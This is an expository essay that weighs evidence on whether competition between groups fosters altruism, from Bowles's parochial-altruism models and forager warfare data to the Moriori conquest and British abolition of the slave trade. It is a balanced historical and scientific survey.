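*The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) simulates Darwin's idea with 20 groups, each with 26 members in a generation. Each person inherits two traits, which determine whether they are altruistic and whether they are tolerant of other groups or hostile to them ("parochial"). An altruist gives up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, which the whole group shares equally. When two groups meet peacefully, a tolerant person gains 0.001 from each tolerant member of the other group. This can add up to 0.026, more than the 0.02 that each person would receive if everyone in their own group were an altruist.

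Altruists do worse than the rest of their own group, as contributors do in any public goods game, and parochial people miss the gains from peaceful contact with other groups. Without war, selection tends to remove both altruism and parochialism.

Only people with both traits, whom Choi and Bowles call parochial altruists, are willing to fight. The more parochial people there are in either group, the more likely a meeting is to be hostile. The chance that hostile groups go to war equals the difference between their shares of parochial altruists, so a difference of 10 percentage points gives a 10% chance of war. War kills 14% of the fighters on both sides. If the stronger side wins, it also kills a quarter of the remaining losers when the shares differ by 10 points, and all of them when the shares differ by 40. The winners' offspring then settle the empty land.

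The simulated population spent most of its time in one of two states. In the peaceful state, about 15% of people were altruists and about 15% were parochial. In the warlike state, both figures were about 85%, three-quarters of the meetings between groups were hostile, and 3.6% of the population died in war each generation. The population could move from the peaceful state to the warlike one in under 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

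In the model, competition produced either selfish people who lived at peace or generous people who killed their neighbours. There was no stable state in which most people were both generous and tolerant, which is the outcome the optimistic claim needs. But the model leaves out reciprocity, and Choi and Bowles deliberately left out another way for altruism to spread, in which successful groups send out more emigrants. Tolerant altruists might do better in a fuller model. Choi and Bowles also say they have not shown that people have the genes the model assumes, and that teaching can redirect or override parochialism.

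Wars were most frequent when between 40% and 70% of people were parochial altruists, because groups then differed most in strength. When nearly everyone was willing to fight, groups were more evenly matched and so fought less, though they had no goodwill toward each other.

### How often foragers died in war

In *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?*, Bowles (2009) asked whether real foragers fought enough for this process to work. Across fifteen archaeological estimates and eight from studies of more recent peoples, war caused an average of 14% of deaths. The estimates ranged from none at Gobero in Niger to 46% at a burial site in Nubia.

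Bowles then worked out the largest cost, *c*\*, that an altruistic trait could have and still spread. With *d* as the share of deaths due to war, the result is

*c*\* = 4*ds* × (*F*/(1 − *F*) + 1/*n*)

Here *n* is the number of group members in a generation, *F* is the share of genetic variation that lies between groups rather than within them, and *s* is the effect of altruists on a group's chance of winning. Nobody can measure *s* for ancient foragers, so Bowles mostly assumed a value of 2. At that value, if one group has 10 percentage points more altruists than another, the less altruistic group would suffer, on average, 1.5 times as many deaths in a conflict.

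For the Tiwi of northern Australia, *d* is 0.10, *F* is 0.04 and *n* is 26, so *c*\* is about 0.064. Altruism could spread even if it reduced altruists' offspring by 6.4% of the average number. Without competition between groups, a reduction of only 3% would shrink altruists from 90% of a group to 10% in about 150 generations.

Fry and Söderberg (2013), in *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands*, questioned whether foragers were so warlike. They collected every killing described in the main early accounts of 21 mobile foraging societies from a standard sample. They found 148 incidents, almost half of them among the Tiwi.

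| Type of incident | Tiwi | Other 20 societies |
|---|---|---|
| Personal dispute | 24 | 50 |
| Feud between families | 0 | 6 |
| Dispute between groups | 38 | 12 |
| Execution of a group member | 0 | 3 |
| Execution of an outsider | 4 | 3 |
| Accident or starvation cannibalism | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 69 | 79 |

In ten of the 21 societies, no incident involved more than one killer. Very few killings were about resources, and many were about jealousy, revenge or insults. Fry and Söderberg concluded that most of the killings were homicides and only a minority were acts of war. They said this was to be expected because mobile foragers have relatives in several bands, own little worth stealing, and can usually walk away from a quarrel.

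Bowles (2013), in *Comment on Fry and Soderberg*, replied that the formula needs the share of all deaths caused by group conflict, which this evidence does not measure. That share can be high even if most killings are personal. If violence caused 30% of deaths in a society, and a third of the victims died in fights between groups, war would account for 10% of deaths. Bowles uses this 10% figure for the Tiwi. It is below the average in Bowles's own data, although the Tiwi are the extreme case in Fry and Söderberg's.

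Bowles also argued that the sample makes foragers look too peaceful because it leaves out archaeological evidence and foragers who lived in permanent settlements, some of whom fought a great deal. He added that the people in the sample lived under the formal authority of states that tried to stop such fighting, and in a more stable climate than their distant ancestors. Fry and Söderberg had objected that some of Bowles's figures include deaths in conflicts with people who were not foragers. Bowles answered that this was true of two estimates, and that removing them lowers the average only from 14% to 13%.

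Archaeologists may be more likely to publish signs of violent death than their absence, which would make Bowles's estimates too high. But many arrows never strike bone, so some killings leave no mark on the skeleton, which would make the estimates too low. Fry and Söderberg count incidents rather than deaths, so a massacre counts the same as a single murder. Some foragers probably fought often enough to satisfy Bowles's formula, but we can't tell from either dataset how common such groups were.

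The genetic part of the argument is weaker. The 1/*n* in the formula is the altruist's own gain from belonging to a group that is more likely to win, so the part of the cost it covers is not really a sacrifice. Without it, the limit for the Tiwi falls from 6.4% to 3.3%, and what remains depends almost entirely on *F*. In *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, Handley and Mathew (2020) note that other researchers have criticised an earlier estimate of *F* by Bowles as inflated. They also cite a study of 27 neighbouring ethnic groups in the Democratic Republic of Congo in which the largest value of *F* was 0.002. With that value, war at the Tiwi rate could support a sacrifice of only about 0.16%. Ancient foragers may have mixed less than modern Congolese, but groups that exchange many members will not differ enough genetically for war to favour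 much altruism.

### Whether the benefits reach outsiders

Groups can differ much more in their customs than in their genes, because migrants bring their genes with them but often adopt local customs. Handley and Mathew studied four herding peoples in northern Kenya, the Borana, Rendille, Samburu and Turkana, who compete for pasture and water and raid one another's cattle. They asked 759 people whether they agreed with 49 social norms. Differences between any two of the peoples accounted for 9% to 22% of the variation in answers, compared with less than 6% for differences between clans or territorial sections of the same people.

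If groups with helpful customs outcompete others, people should feel most obliged to help those who share their customs. Handley and Mathew tested this with 16 short stories in which someone could help or harm a stranger. The stranger came from the same clan for some participants, and from another clan or another people for others. All participants judged whether the action was right. When the cultural difference between the two groups rose from 5% to 15%, the predicted chance that a participant would favour cooperation fell by nearly half.

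The benefits were mostly limited to the ethnic group. Turkana norms discourage raids on nearly a million other Turkana but encourage raids on other peoples. In one Turkana area, cattle raiding causes half of deaths among adult men. Elders sometimes try to negotiate peace, since everyone can see the harm the raids do, but the norms persist.

Support for helping fell least with cultural distance in two stories, about sharing relief food with a hungry woman and helping an injured man on his way to hospital. This looks like concern for people in need, whoever they are. However, participants were only judging what would be right, and Handley and Mathew suggest that these norms may have come from the Kenyan state, which helps provide food relief and hospitals.

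The Rendille were also unusually friendly towards the Samburu, and supported cooperation with them more often than with another Rendille clan, even though they share more customs with other Rendille. The Rendille are fewer and militarily weaker than the Samburu and depend on good relations with them, so they may be friendly more out of need than because of competition between cultures.

The study's results fit the theory but do not show that competition created the norms. Cultural difference and geographical distance were also closely correlated (0.93), so their effects are hard to separate in a sample of four peoples.

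Studies of war survivors come closer to showing cause and effect. *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (Bauer, Blattman and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 19 such studies and reanalysed the data from 16. People exposed to more violence tended to cooperate more afterwards, often for many years. In Sierra Leone, members of households that had suffered directly in the civil war were 6.5 percentage points more likely than others to attend community meetings. They also joined more groups and did more work on local roads.

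The experiments that distinguished between insiders and outsiders found benefits only for insiders:

- In Sierra Leone, victims of violence were 23 percentage points less selfish than other people when they divided money with someone from their own village. They were no more generous than others towards people from a distant village.
- Young footballers in Sierra Leone who had experienced more violence gave more to their teammates but no more to their opponents. They also received more yellow and red cards.
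- In Georgia, children whom the 2008 war had affected more were less selfish towards their classmates, but not towards children outside the class.

In Tajikistan, where neighbours had often fought each other, exposure to violence reduced trust within villages. The effect was strongest where the opposing sides lived side by side and any villager might belong to the enemy.

Researchers could not assign violence at random in any of these studies. Attackers may have targeted prominent families, who were already more active in their communities, though the researchers tried to account for this. If the effect is real, it suggests that people respond to danger by supporting their own side, as one might expect if past wars had favoured such a response. The effect appears within a single lifetime, so it is not itself selection between groups.

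Competition between companies is much gentler. In *The origins of human prosociality* (2018), Patrick Francois, Thomas Fujiwara and Tanguy van Ypersele measured trust using survey answers about whether most people can be trusted. Trust was higher among people who worked in more competitive industries. It rose when workers moved into such industries, when competition increased in American states, and when a laboratory experiment made groups compete. Handley and Mathew call this work the most direct support so far for the theory that competition between groups spreads cooperative norms.

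The benefit may have reached outsiders here, since the question was about "most people" rather than colleagues. But trust is a belief about how others will behave, so employees whose firm can survive only if they work well together may learn that people are reliable without becoming kinder. Companies also compete under laws that stop them from attacking one another, and workers from a failed firm can take jobs with its rivals, while the losers of a cattle raid have no such protection.

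### Coalitions against bullies

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm proposed an explanation for human cooperation that does not require war. In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), he described how members of small foraging bands jointly restrain anyone who tries to dominate them. They begin with ridicule and criticism, and may go on to shun, abandon or kill the offender. Richard Lee recorded one such case among the !Kung of southern Africa, in which a community ambushed a man who had already killed several people. The men shot him with poisoned arrows, and after he died the women joined them in stabbing the body with spears, so that everyone shared the responsibility.

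Weapons and planning make this possible. A strong man may win every fist fight, but he has to sleep, and several ordinary men with spears can kill him at little risk to themselves. In *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*, Wrangham (2021) proposes that planned killings of this kind, which nobody has observed in chimpanzees or any other vertebrate, changed human nature. If groups regularly killed their most violent members, later generations would have inherited calmer temperaments. Wrangham calls this self-domestication, because farmers have changed animals in a similar way by breeding from the tamer ones. The first signs of it in humans date from about 300,000 years ago, so it may have been going on for 12,000 generations or more.

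This process works only if the rest of the group can overpower the bully. Like other kinds of punishment, it can enforce cruel rules as well as kind ones. It favours people who avoid angering their group, whether or not they care about anyone. But a calmer temperament might help people meet strangers without fighting, so outsiders could benefit by accident.

Both explanations could be partly true, but several kinds of evidence would help to show which mattered more.

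One is timing, because the sites in Bowles's data are all at most about 16,000 years old, but the signs of self-domestication are far older. Evidence of frequent killing between groups 300,000 years ago would strengthen the war hypothesis. The lack of such evidence counts only slightly against it, because few skeletons survive from that time.

Living people offer another test. If war produced human generosity, peoples with a long history of fighting their neighbours should be the most generous, and their generosity should usually come with hostility to outsiders. If coalitions produced it, peoples who have rarely fought wars should be just as generous, as long as they have kept bullies under control.

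Researchers could also look at how many children men had before they were executed. Executing an aggressive man does little to change the next generation if he has already raised a large family. Fry and Söderberg found only three executions within groups among their 148 incidents. This is consistent with the claim that coalitions keep order, since a credible threat rarely has to be carried out. It is a bigger problem for the claim that executions changed human genes, because a threat changes the next generation only if it affects who has children. But shunned men might also have had trouble finding wives, which would have had a similar effect to execution.

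The two processes may have depended on each other. *Collective action and the collaborative brain* describes a mathematical model in which conflict between groups came first and encouraged coalitions within them, though this still needs evidence, according to the paper. A band that had learned to ambush its enemies would already have known how to act together against a bully among its own members.

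### War and the growth of states

Foraging bands had a few dozen members, but some ancient empires had tens of millions. Peter Turchin, a scientist who studies history with mathematical models, thinks war was a major cause of this growth. Large states need institutions that make strangers cooperate, such as a civil service or a shared religion. These take a lot of resources to maintain and tend to decay, but a state that loses them is more likely to lose its wars.

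Turchin and colleagues tested this in *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (2013). They simulated Africa and Eurasia from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE, starting with many small farming communities. Burdensome institutions tended to disappear unless intense warfare destroyed the communities that lacked them. Warfare became more intense as chariots and cavalry spread from the Eurasian steppe. The model accounted for 65% of the variation in where and when large states appeared, but only 16% when the researchers removed the spread of military technology.

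A larger 2022 study by Turchin and colleagues, *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, used historical data on 373 societies to compare 17 possible causes of growth in population, territory and government. Farming and military technology, especially cavalry and iron weapons, predicted later growth best. Theories that explained large states by their public services or by class conflict did much worse.

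These results support the claim that competition leads people to cooperate on a larger scale, but they provide little evidence about kindness. An empire can raise a large army by conscription and feed it with taxes that people are afraid to refuse, and many of the most complex ancient societies kept slaves. People in a large state can often deal safely with strangers whom their ancestors would have raided, which is a gain. But many of those strangers became fellow subjects only because one group conquered the other.

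### Whether violence has declined

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that violence has declined over thousands of years. He estimated that war caused about 15% of deaths in societies without states, but only about 3% in the twentieth century, even counting genocides and famines that governments caused. The 15% figure relies partly on the same kind of evidence Bowles used, so Fry and Söderberg's objections apply to it too. His case is stronger for murder. In Western Europe, homicide rates fell at least tenfold between the late Middle Ages and the twentieth century.

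The main dispute is about war since 1945. The great powers have mostly avoided fighting one another directly, and Pinker thinks this probably reflects a real change. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb analysed wars over the past 2,000 years in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2016). They found no clear trend in the time between the largest wars. A few enormous wars account for most of the deaths, so the average death toll over any peaceful period will badly underestimate the danger.

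Eighty years is too short to settle the matter. If wars on the scale of the Second World War happen at random about once a century, the chance of getting through 80 years without one is about 45%. If the risk has halved, the chance rises to 67%, so 80 years without one only slightly favours the lower risk. Pinker has replied that in the book he described a decline that had already happened and did not promise that it would last.

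The political scientist Bear Braumoeller, in *Only the Dead* (2019), objected to measuring war by deaths per head of world population. That figure can fall because the population has grown, even if states are as ready to fight as ever. He instead studied how often states that could plausibly fight one another started conflicts, and how deadly wars became once they had begun. This rate of starting conflicts did not fall steadily after 1945, though it dropped after the Cold War. He found no sign that wars had become less likely to grow very large.

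Recent events have made it harder to defend the claim that war is in steady decline. According to Uppsala University's *UCDP: record number of conflicts between states* (2026), there were 65 armed conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946. Eight were between states, also a record, up from two in 2023. Organised violence killed about 244,600 people, including 94,700 in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Deaths from deliberate attacks on civilians rose more than fivefold in a year to about 76,500, mainly because of massacres at El Fasher in Sudan. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict Trends*, reports that more people died in battle in the past five years than in the previous twenty.

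But the number of people at risk has also grown. About 60 million people die each year, so organised violence accounted for roughly 0.4% of deaths in 2025. This is far below Bowles's 14% for foragers, even if that figure is several times too high. A single year is not a fair comparison with an average over centuries, since it may not include a great war. Even so, the average person is probably much less likely to die in a war today than in many societies without states, although the number of wars is rising and another very large one could happen.

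### How much of the decline competition explains

If Turchin is right that war created large states, competition indirectly explains part of the decline in violence. Those states then reduced violence by forbidding their subjects to fight one another. In a reply to Fry and Söderberg, Bowles noted that violence between groups was extremely frequent among the Iñupiaq of Alaska before state authority reached them, while later accounts of northern peoples describe almost none. Herders who can take a dispute to court have less reason to raid their neighbours and less need of a reputation for revenge. They may still compete for land and customers, but the state punishes them for killing their rivals.

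Pinker attributes much of the decline in violence to states and trade, along with the growing influence of women, wider contact between peoples and the use of reason. Trade involves competition, but it reduces violence mainly by making other people more valuable alive than dead. This depends on those people having something to offer, and it does not always prevent war. The European powers traded heavily with one another before they went to war in 1914.

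Competition between states is also a poor explanation for the absence of war between great powers since 1945, because they competed just as hard before 1914. Nuclear weapons were new, and they let each side destroy the other even after losing a war. Alliances and the growing rejection of conquest may also have helped, and historians disagree about how much of the peace is due to nuclear weapons. But deterrence doesn't depend on goodwill, and it protects only those who can retaliate or have an ally who will. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided attacking each other's cities while they armed opposing sides in Angola, where hundreds of thousands of people died.

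## The human record between groups of unequal power

A Turkana herder who steals cattle can expect a raid in return, but many other peoples have faced opponents they could not hurt back. Both sides were human and could learn each other's language, trade and make promises, so if the weaker side did badly, it was not because the two sides were unable to negotiate. The comparison is still rough, because they often differed in other ways, such as their immunity to disease. Conquests also leave more records than cases where a strong people left a weak one alone, so the best-known examples probably make strong peoples' treatment of weak ones look worse than it was.

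### The Americas after 1492

*Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying* (Koch, Brierley and colleagues, 2019) combsined 119 regional estimates of the population of the Americas before Columbus arrived. Its best estimate is 60.5 million, and the middle half of its range runs from about 45 to 78 million. By 1600 about 6 million people were left, a loss of 90%.

Most of them died of diseases such as smallpox, measles and influenza, to which people in the Americas had no immunity. A single smallpox epidemic in 1520 killed an estimated 30% to 50% of the indigenous people of Mexico. Koch and colleagues list eight major diseases, and if each killed 30% of those still alive, only about 6% of the population would survive them all. Infections often spread ahead of the Europeans, killing many people who had never met one. These deaths left the survivors much weaker, but they are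 poor evidence of how the strong choose to treat the weak, because most were unintended.

Deaths from violence are harder to count than deaths from disease, partly because violence made the epidemics worse. Koch and colleagues give no separate figure for them. People whom the conquerors had enslaved or driven off their land were often hungry and had nobody to nurse them, so more of them died of each infection. The demographer Massimo Livi-Bacci has argued that on Hispaniola, the first island the Spanish settled, forced labour and the break-up of families caused most of the population decline before smallpox arrived in 1518. But Koch and colleagues date the first outbreak of disease there to 1497. The dispute is hard to settle because estimates of the island's population in 1492 range from 60,000 to 8 million.

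The conquerors' treatment of the survivors is better evidence. Spanish settlers held grants that entitled them to tribute and labour from whole villages. Some Spaniards objected, and after a long campaign by the friar Bartolomé de las Casas, the Crown issued laws in 1542 that banned the enslavement of Indians and were meant to phase out the grants. Settlers in Peru rebelled and killed the viceroy who tried to enforce the laws. Faced with a threat the villagers could not have made, the Crown gave way on the grants.

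### The Moriori of the Chatham Islands

Disease played a smaller part in the conquest of the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of mainland New Zealand. The Moriori, a Polynesian people, had lived there for centuries under a law against killing, which they credited to an ancestor named Nunuku. Te Ara's *Chatham Islands*, an entry in New Zealand's official encyclopedia, estimates that they numbered about 2,000 before Europeans arrived and under 1,700 by 1835, after sealers had brought new diseases.

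Late that year, about 900 people from two Māori tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, landed in the Chathams from a ship they had seized in Wellington. During wars in the 1820s, neighbours with muskets had pressured them to leave their homeland. A man who had visited the Chathams told them that the islands were full of food and that the people there had no weapons and did not know how to fight. Many of the newcomers were sick when they landed, and the Moriori nursed them back to health.

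The newcomers then began walking across the islands and claiming the land. About 1,000 Moriori men met to decide what to do. According to Te Ara's *The British*, the younger men wanted to fight because the Moriori outnumbered the newcomers two to one, but the elders insisted that Nunuku's law was a covenant with their gods. The attacks began as soon as the men went home.

The New Zealand Government's *Deed of Settlement of Historical Claims* (2020) includes a history of these events that the Moriori and the government agreed on. It puts the number killed at around 300, about a sixth of the population. The invaders enslaved the survivors and forbade them to marry or have children. Moriori elders recorded 1,561 deaths between 1835 and 1863, many of them from disease or despair, and in 1862 only 101 Moriori remained.

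The invaders' advantage came from their experience of war and the Moriori refusal to kill, not from numbers. In the models, a population of unconditional cooperators does well until a defector arrives. The Moriori had kept the peace among themselves by ostracising anyone who broke Nunuku's law, but ostracism was no threat to invaders who did not want to join their community. Competition between tribes of similar strength had made the invaders good at war and given them a reason to leave home, but it had not led them to treat a weaker people well.

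### Why trade and language gave so little protection

Suppose a farmer grows 10 units of food a year and needs 4 to live on. A trader who bargains with the farmer might get half of the remaining 6. A master who enslaves the farmer gets all 6, minus the food used to guard a slave, so slavery yields more than trade if guarding uses less than 3 units. If the farmer grows 20 units, slavery yields more as long as guarding uses less than 8. Having more to offer can therefore put a defenceless person in more danger. The models of unequal players leave out this possibility because no player in them can take another's endowment by force.

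Trade with third parties can make things worse for the weaker group. The invaders of the Chatham Islands used enslaved Moriori to grow potatoes, which they sold to whalers and later to the Australian goldfields, and each new customer made the slaves more valuable.

Being able to talk did not help the Moriori much either, since a promise protects the weaker side only if the stronger side would lose something by breaking it or thinks it wrong to do so. Talk also contributed to the attack, since the invaders went to the Chathams because of what a visitor had said about the Moriori.

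On the mainland, Māori conquerors often strengthened their claim to land by marrying into the defeated tribe, which gave the losers relatives among the winners. The invaders of the Chathams generally prohibited marriage with Moriori, so very few Moriori gained that protection.

### Weaker peoples who did better

Some weak peoples have protected themselves by joining a coalition. Tlaxcala, a state in central Mexico, was an enemy of the Aztecs, and its soldiers made up a large part of the army with which Hernán Cortés took the Aztec capital in 1521. The Spanish Crown rewarded Tlaxcala by letting it keep its own government and excusing it from some burdens that other towns bore. The Crown continued to honour these privileges after it no longer needed Tlaxcala's soldiers, though less fully over time.

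The Moriori had no army to offer, and for more than a century they got very little. In 1836 the British Resident in New Zealand warned New South Wales that the invasion might end in "extermination or enslavement", but the authorities there did nothing. Britain annexed the islands in 1842 but stationed no official there until the 1850s. The Moriori officially gained their freedom only in 1863. In 1870 a land court awarded 97.3% of the land to Ngāti Mutunga, although nearly all the Māori had returned to the mainland by then.

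The Moriori eventually won a binding settlement through the law. In 1975 New Zealand set up the Waitangi Tribunal to hear claims that the Crown had broken its 1840 treaty with Māori. The Moriori, who had been petitioning since 1862, filed claims in 1988, according to Scoop's *Crown And Moriori Sign A Deed Of Settlement* (2020). The Tribunal concluded that the Crown should have secured at least half the land for them. The New Zealand Parliament's *Moriori Claims Settlement Act 2021* put the settlement into law. The Moriori received an apology, some culturally important land, a half share of the main island's lagoon and NZ$18 million, about NZ$9,000 for each of the roughly 2,000 registered members. Maui Solomon, one of their leaders, told Waatea News (2021) that the sum did not seem much for an act of genocide, but that the negotiators could get no more.

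Two thousand people could not have forced New Zealand, a country of five million, to agree to the settlement. They relied on a tribunal that existed largely because Māori, who are far more numerous, had spent years demanding that the government honour the treaty. Once a rule applies to everyone, it can protect people too weak to have won it themselves. But the settlement cost New Zealand very little, and it came long after the people who had suffered most had died.

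### The Atlantic slave trade

The collapse of the Indigenous population of the Americas left European colonists short of workers, and they turned to enslaved Africans. SlaveVoyages (2008), a database of about 36,000 voyages, estimates that slave ships left Africa with 12.5 million captives and landed 10.7 million, so about one in seven died on the way. Before 1820, perhaps three times as many enslaved Africans as Europeans crossed the Atlantic.

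The people who ran this trade cooperated well with one another. European captains bought most of their captives from African merchants and rulers. Marginal Revolution's *Atlantic Cataclysm* (2025) quotes the historian David Eltis, who finds "a sense of equality between buyer and seller" on the African coast, at least until late in the period. Both sides had reputations to protect and expected to meet again. Their cooperation, like that of a price-fixing cartel, harmed people outside the bargain.

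Britain banned its own slave trade in 1807 and passed a law in 1833 to free the slaves in its colonies. It also spent decades trying to stop other countries' slave ships. This episode is the hardest to reconcile with the view that the strong never give up an advantage for the sake of the weak. But three centuries of slave trading are just as hard to reconcile with the idea that cooperation and commerce make people good.

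### What abolition cost Britain

When Parliament voted to end the slave trade, British ships were carrying about half the slaves crossing the Atlantic, and British colonies produced 55% of the world's sugar. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) estimates that Britain lost about 5,000 lives, mostly to disease, and an average of 1.8% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867 by opposing the trade.

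| Source of loss | Share of national income per year |
|---|---|
| Naval, legal and diplomatic costs | 0.05% |
| Compensation to slave-owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Lost slave trade, including supplies to traders | 0.55% |
| Lost exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Lost exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23% |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24% |

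The items add up to 1.95%, not 1.8%. The difference equals the entry for exports to West Africa, so Kaufmann and Pape may have included those exports in another item. More importantly, direct spending and compensation account for only 0.14%. Nearly all the rest is income that Britain would have earned, on their estimates, if it had kept trading in slaves and using more slave labour. Giving up that income was a real sacrifice, but it is different from paying 1.8% of national income in taxes to help strangers. For comparison, rich countries' aid without commercial conditions averaged 0.23% of their income between 1975 and 1996.

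Britain's naval campaign against the slave trade achieved less than its supporters hoped. At its peak it used over 14% of the Royal Navy's fleet, and it freed about 150,000 people, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025). Slave ships still carried an average of 525,000 people across the Atlantic per decade from 1811 to 1850. The trade fell most after 1850, when Brazil began to enforce its ban under pressure from British warships.

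### Whether slavery still paid

Eric Williams, a historian who later became prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain gave up slavery because it was no longer profitable. In his account, worn-out soil, debt and overproduction had ruined the sugar colonies, while British industry had outgrown the protected trade that supported them. He thought campaigners helped, but that economic change decided the outcome.

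The historian Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that public pressure had forced Britain to damage a thriving business. According to The New York Review of Books, Drescher used the kind of trade statistics Williams had relied on and found that the West Indies' share of British trade peaked in the early nineteenth century and began a long decline only well after 1807. In the 35 years after abolition, sugar production fell by nearly a quarter in the British West Indies and more than tripled in rival slave economies, so the decline looks more like a result of abolition than its cause.

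Kaufmann and Pape regard Williams's theory as discredited, but it still has defenders. Drescher (2011), in *Antislavery Debates*, lists Selwyn Carrington and David Ryden among the historians who disagree with *Econocide*. The New York Review of Books points out that Drescher never explained why so many people at the time believed the colonies were failing. Members of Parliament could have voted on a false belief about profits. However, opponents of abolition energetically publicised its likely costs, and 769 Sheffield cutlers signed a petition against the slave trade in 1789 even though they expected to lose exports.

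These objections do not rule out a subtler economic account. Eltis suggests that British employers came to value workers who laboured for wages so that they could buy things, which made forced labour seem backward. This could have made abolition easier to support even while slavery was still profitable.

### Revolts

Enslaved people were weak, but they could still resist. By one estimate, captives rebelled on as many as one voyage in ten, so captains had to pay for extra crew and weapons. Such resistance raises the cost of guarding in the farmer example.

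The largest slave revolt began in 1791 in Saint-Domingue, a French colony where slaves outnumbered white colonists by more than ten to one. French officials there abolished slavery in 1793, partly to win the rebels' help against Spanish and British forces, and the government in Paris extended abolition to its other colonies in 1794. In 1802 Napoleon sent armies to regain control of Guadeloupe and Saint-Domingue, and the former slaves stayed free only in the colony where they defeated the French. The French won in Guadeloupe and restored slavery, which lasted until 1848. In Saint-Domingue the former slaves, helped by yellow fever, defeated the French and founded Haiti in 1804.

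According to Drescher, the leaders of some smaller slave revolts, including those in Demerara in 1823 and Jamaica in 1831, tried to limit violence and negotiate. They lost, but they strengthened the abolitionists in Britain and increased pressure for emancipation. Their restraint could help them only because many people in Britain already sympathised with them.

### Threats and convictions

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson developed a general theory of concessions made under threat in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000). Suppose the poor are about to revolt, and the rich offer them yearly payments to go home. Once the crowd has gone, the rich can stop paying, and it may be years before another crowd gathers. The poor therefore have little reason to accept the offer. Giving them the vote solves this problem because they can then set taxes themselves, even after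 the threat of revolt has passed. Britain's Reform Act of 1832, which gave the vote to much of the middle class, followed widespread riots, and the prime minister, Lord Grey, said he wanted to prevent a revolution.

The theory works less well where those who gained rights posed little danger, and moral conviction explains these cases better than fear does. Women in New Zealand won the vote in 1893 after a campaign of petitions, and few men can have feared that they would overthrow the government. Africans held on Portuguese slave ships had even less power over the British Parliament, yet Britain sent warships to stop those ships.

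Kaufmann and Pape trace the movement against slavery mainly to Protestants outside the Church of England, whose three largest groups made up only about 3.5% of English adults in 1807. The campaigners saw slavery as one of several connected evils, along with a corrupt aristocracy and Church, for which God would punish England. They cared more about saving their own country than about the equality of all people. Someone who frees slaves to avoid God's anger is partly responding to a threat, although one made on behalf of the weak. But slavery could only count as a sin if the slaves' suffering mattered.

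A group this small needed allies. Britain's main parties were often so evenly matched that religious campaigners could decide which one governed. In 1832 the campaigners helped the Whigs win power and pass the Reform Act, and could insist on emancipation in return. Almost 1.5 million people signed petitions for it in 1833. Fear of unrest helps explain why middle-class reformers got the vote, but not why so many of them used their influence on behalf of slaves.

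Competition between parties therefore helped outsiders in this case only because some of the people whose support the parties needed already cared about those outsiders. The Moriori had no such movement behind them and remained slaves on British territory for two decades after 1842, while the Royal Navy was hunting slave ships in the Atlantic.

### Whether abolition had to happen

According to Kaufmann and Pape, most Britons thought slavery immoral by the middle of the eighteenth century, but no significant movement against it emerged until the 1780s. Eltis dates the change in opinion later, and describes public support for the slave trade as unquestioning until the last quarter of the century. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown stresses the gap between holding a principle and feeling compelled to act on it, as people who learned about the slave trade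 were often horrified but did nothing.

Brown thinks the American Revolution helped close that gap. Britain had lost a war against colonists who talked constantly of liberty, and many Britons wanted to feel that their country was still virtuous. According to the publisher's summary of Brown's *Moral Capital*, opposing slavery became a mark of virtue instead of a sign of eccentricity. If Britain had kept its American colonies, the movement might have started much later and would have faced a larger and richer group of slave-owners within the empire.

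In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill draws on Brown's work to argue that abolition was far from inevitable. Slavery ended later in Cuba (1886) and Brazil (1888), but Britain had spent decades pressing both to stop importing slaves. These abolitions are therefore weaker evidence against his view than they would be if the two societies had reached the same conclusion independently.

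But some early steps against slavery did not depend on the British campaign. Vermont banned adult slavery in 1777, Pennsylvania passed a law for gradual emancipation in 1780, and the enslaved people of Saint-Domingue freed themselves. Drescher reports that two-thirds of Manchester's eligible men signed the town's first petition against the slave trade in 1787. Since the idea could spread so fast, some other event might well have set off the campaign if there had been no American war.

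Neither moral progress nor economic growth made abolition permanent. Napoleon restored slavery in Guadeloupe eight years after France had abolished it, and in the 1940s Nazi Germany, a modern industrial economy, forced millions of people to work in its factories and on its farms.

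## The human record with other species

Unlike the Moriori, who could petition a government for more than a century and were eventually covered by a law made for others, animals cannot petition, join a coalition or make an agreement. Apart from the diseases they carry and a few dangerous species, they also pose little threat to people. How humans treat them depends on their value to humans and on what humans care about.

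Most of the harm people do to animals comes from use and indifference rather than cruelty. Someone who tortures a cat for fun is being cruel. A farmer who kills a pig wants the meat, and would be just as happy to get it without the pig suffering. A company that clears a forest to grow palm oil may never think about the orangutans in it. Nobody has counted acts of deliberate cruelty worldwide, but they are almost certainly far fewer than the trillion or more animals that people kill for food each year.

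### The loss of large animals

Before humans spread around the world, most continents had many more large animals than they do now. Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024), in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, count 57 species of plant-eating land mammals that weighed a tonne or more, of which only 11 survived to 1000 AD. The lost species include mammoths, giant ground sloths and a giant marsupial. Few small animals or plants died out in the same period.

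The order of the losses roughly follows the spread of humans. Australia lost most of its large animals between 60,000 and 40,000 years ago, and the Americas lost most of theirs starting about 20,000 to 15,000 years ago. The extinctions came about 1,000 years ago on Madagascar and about 600 years ago in New Zealand.

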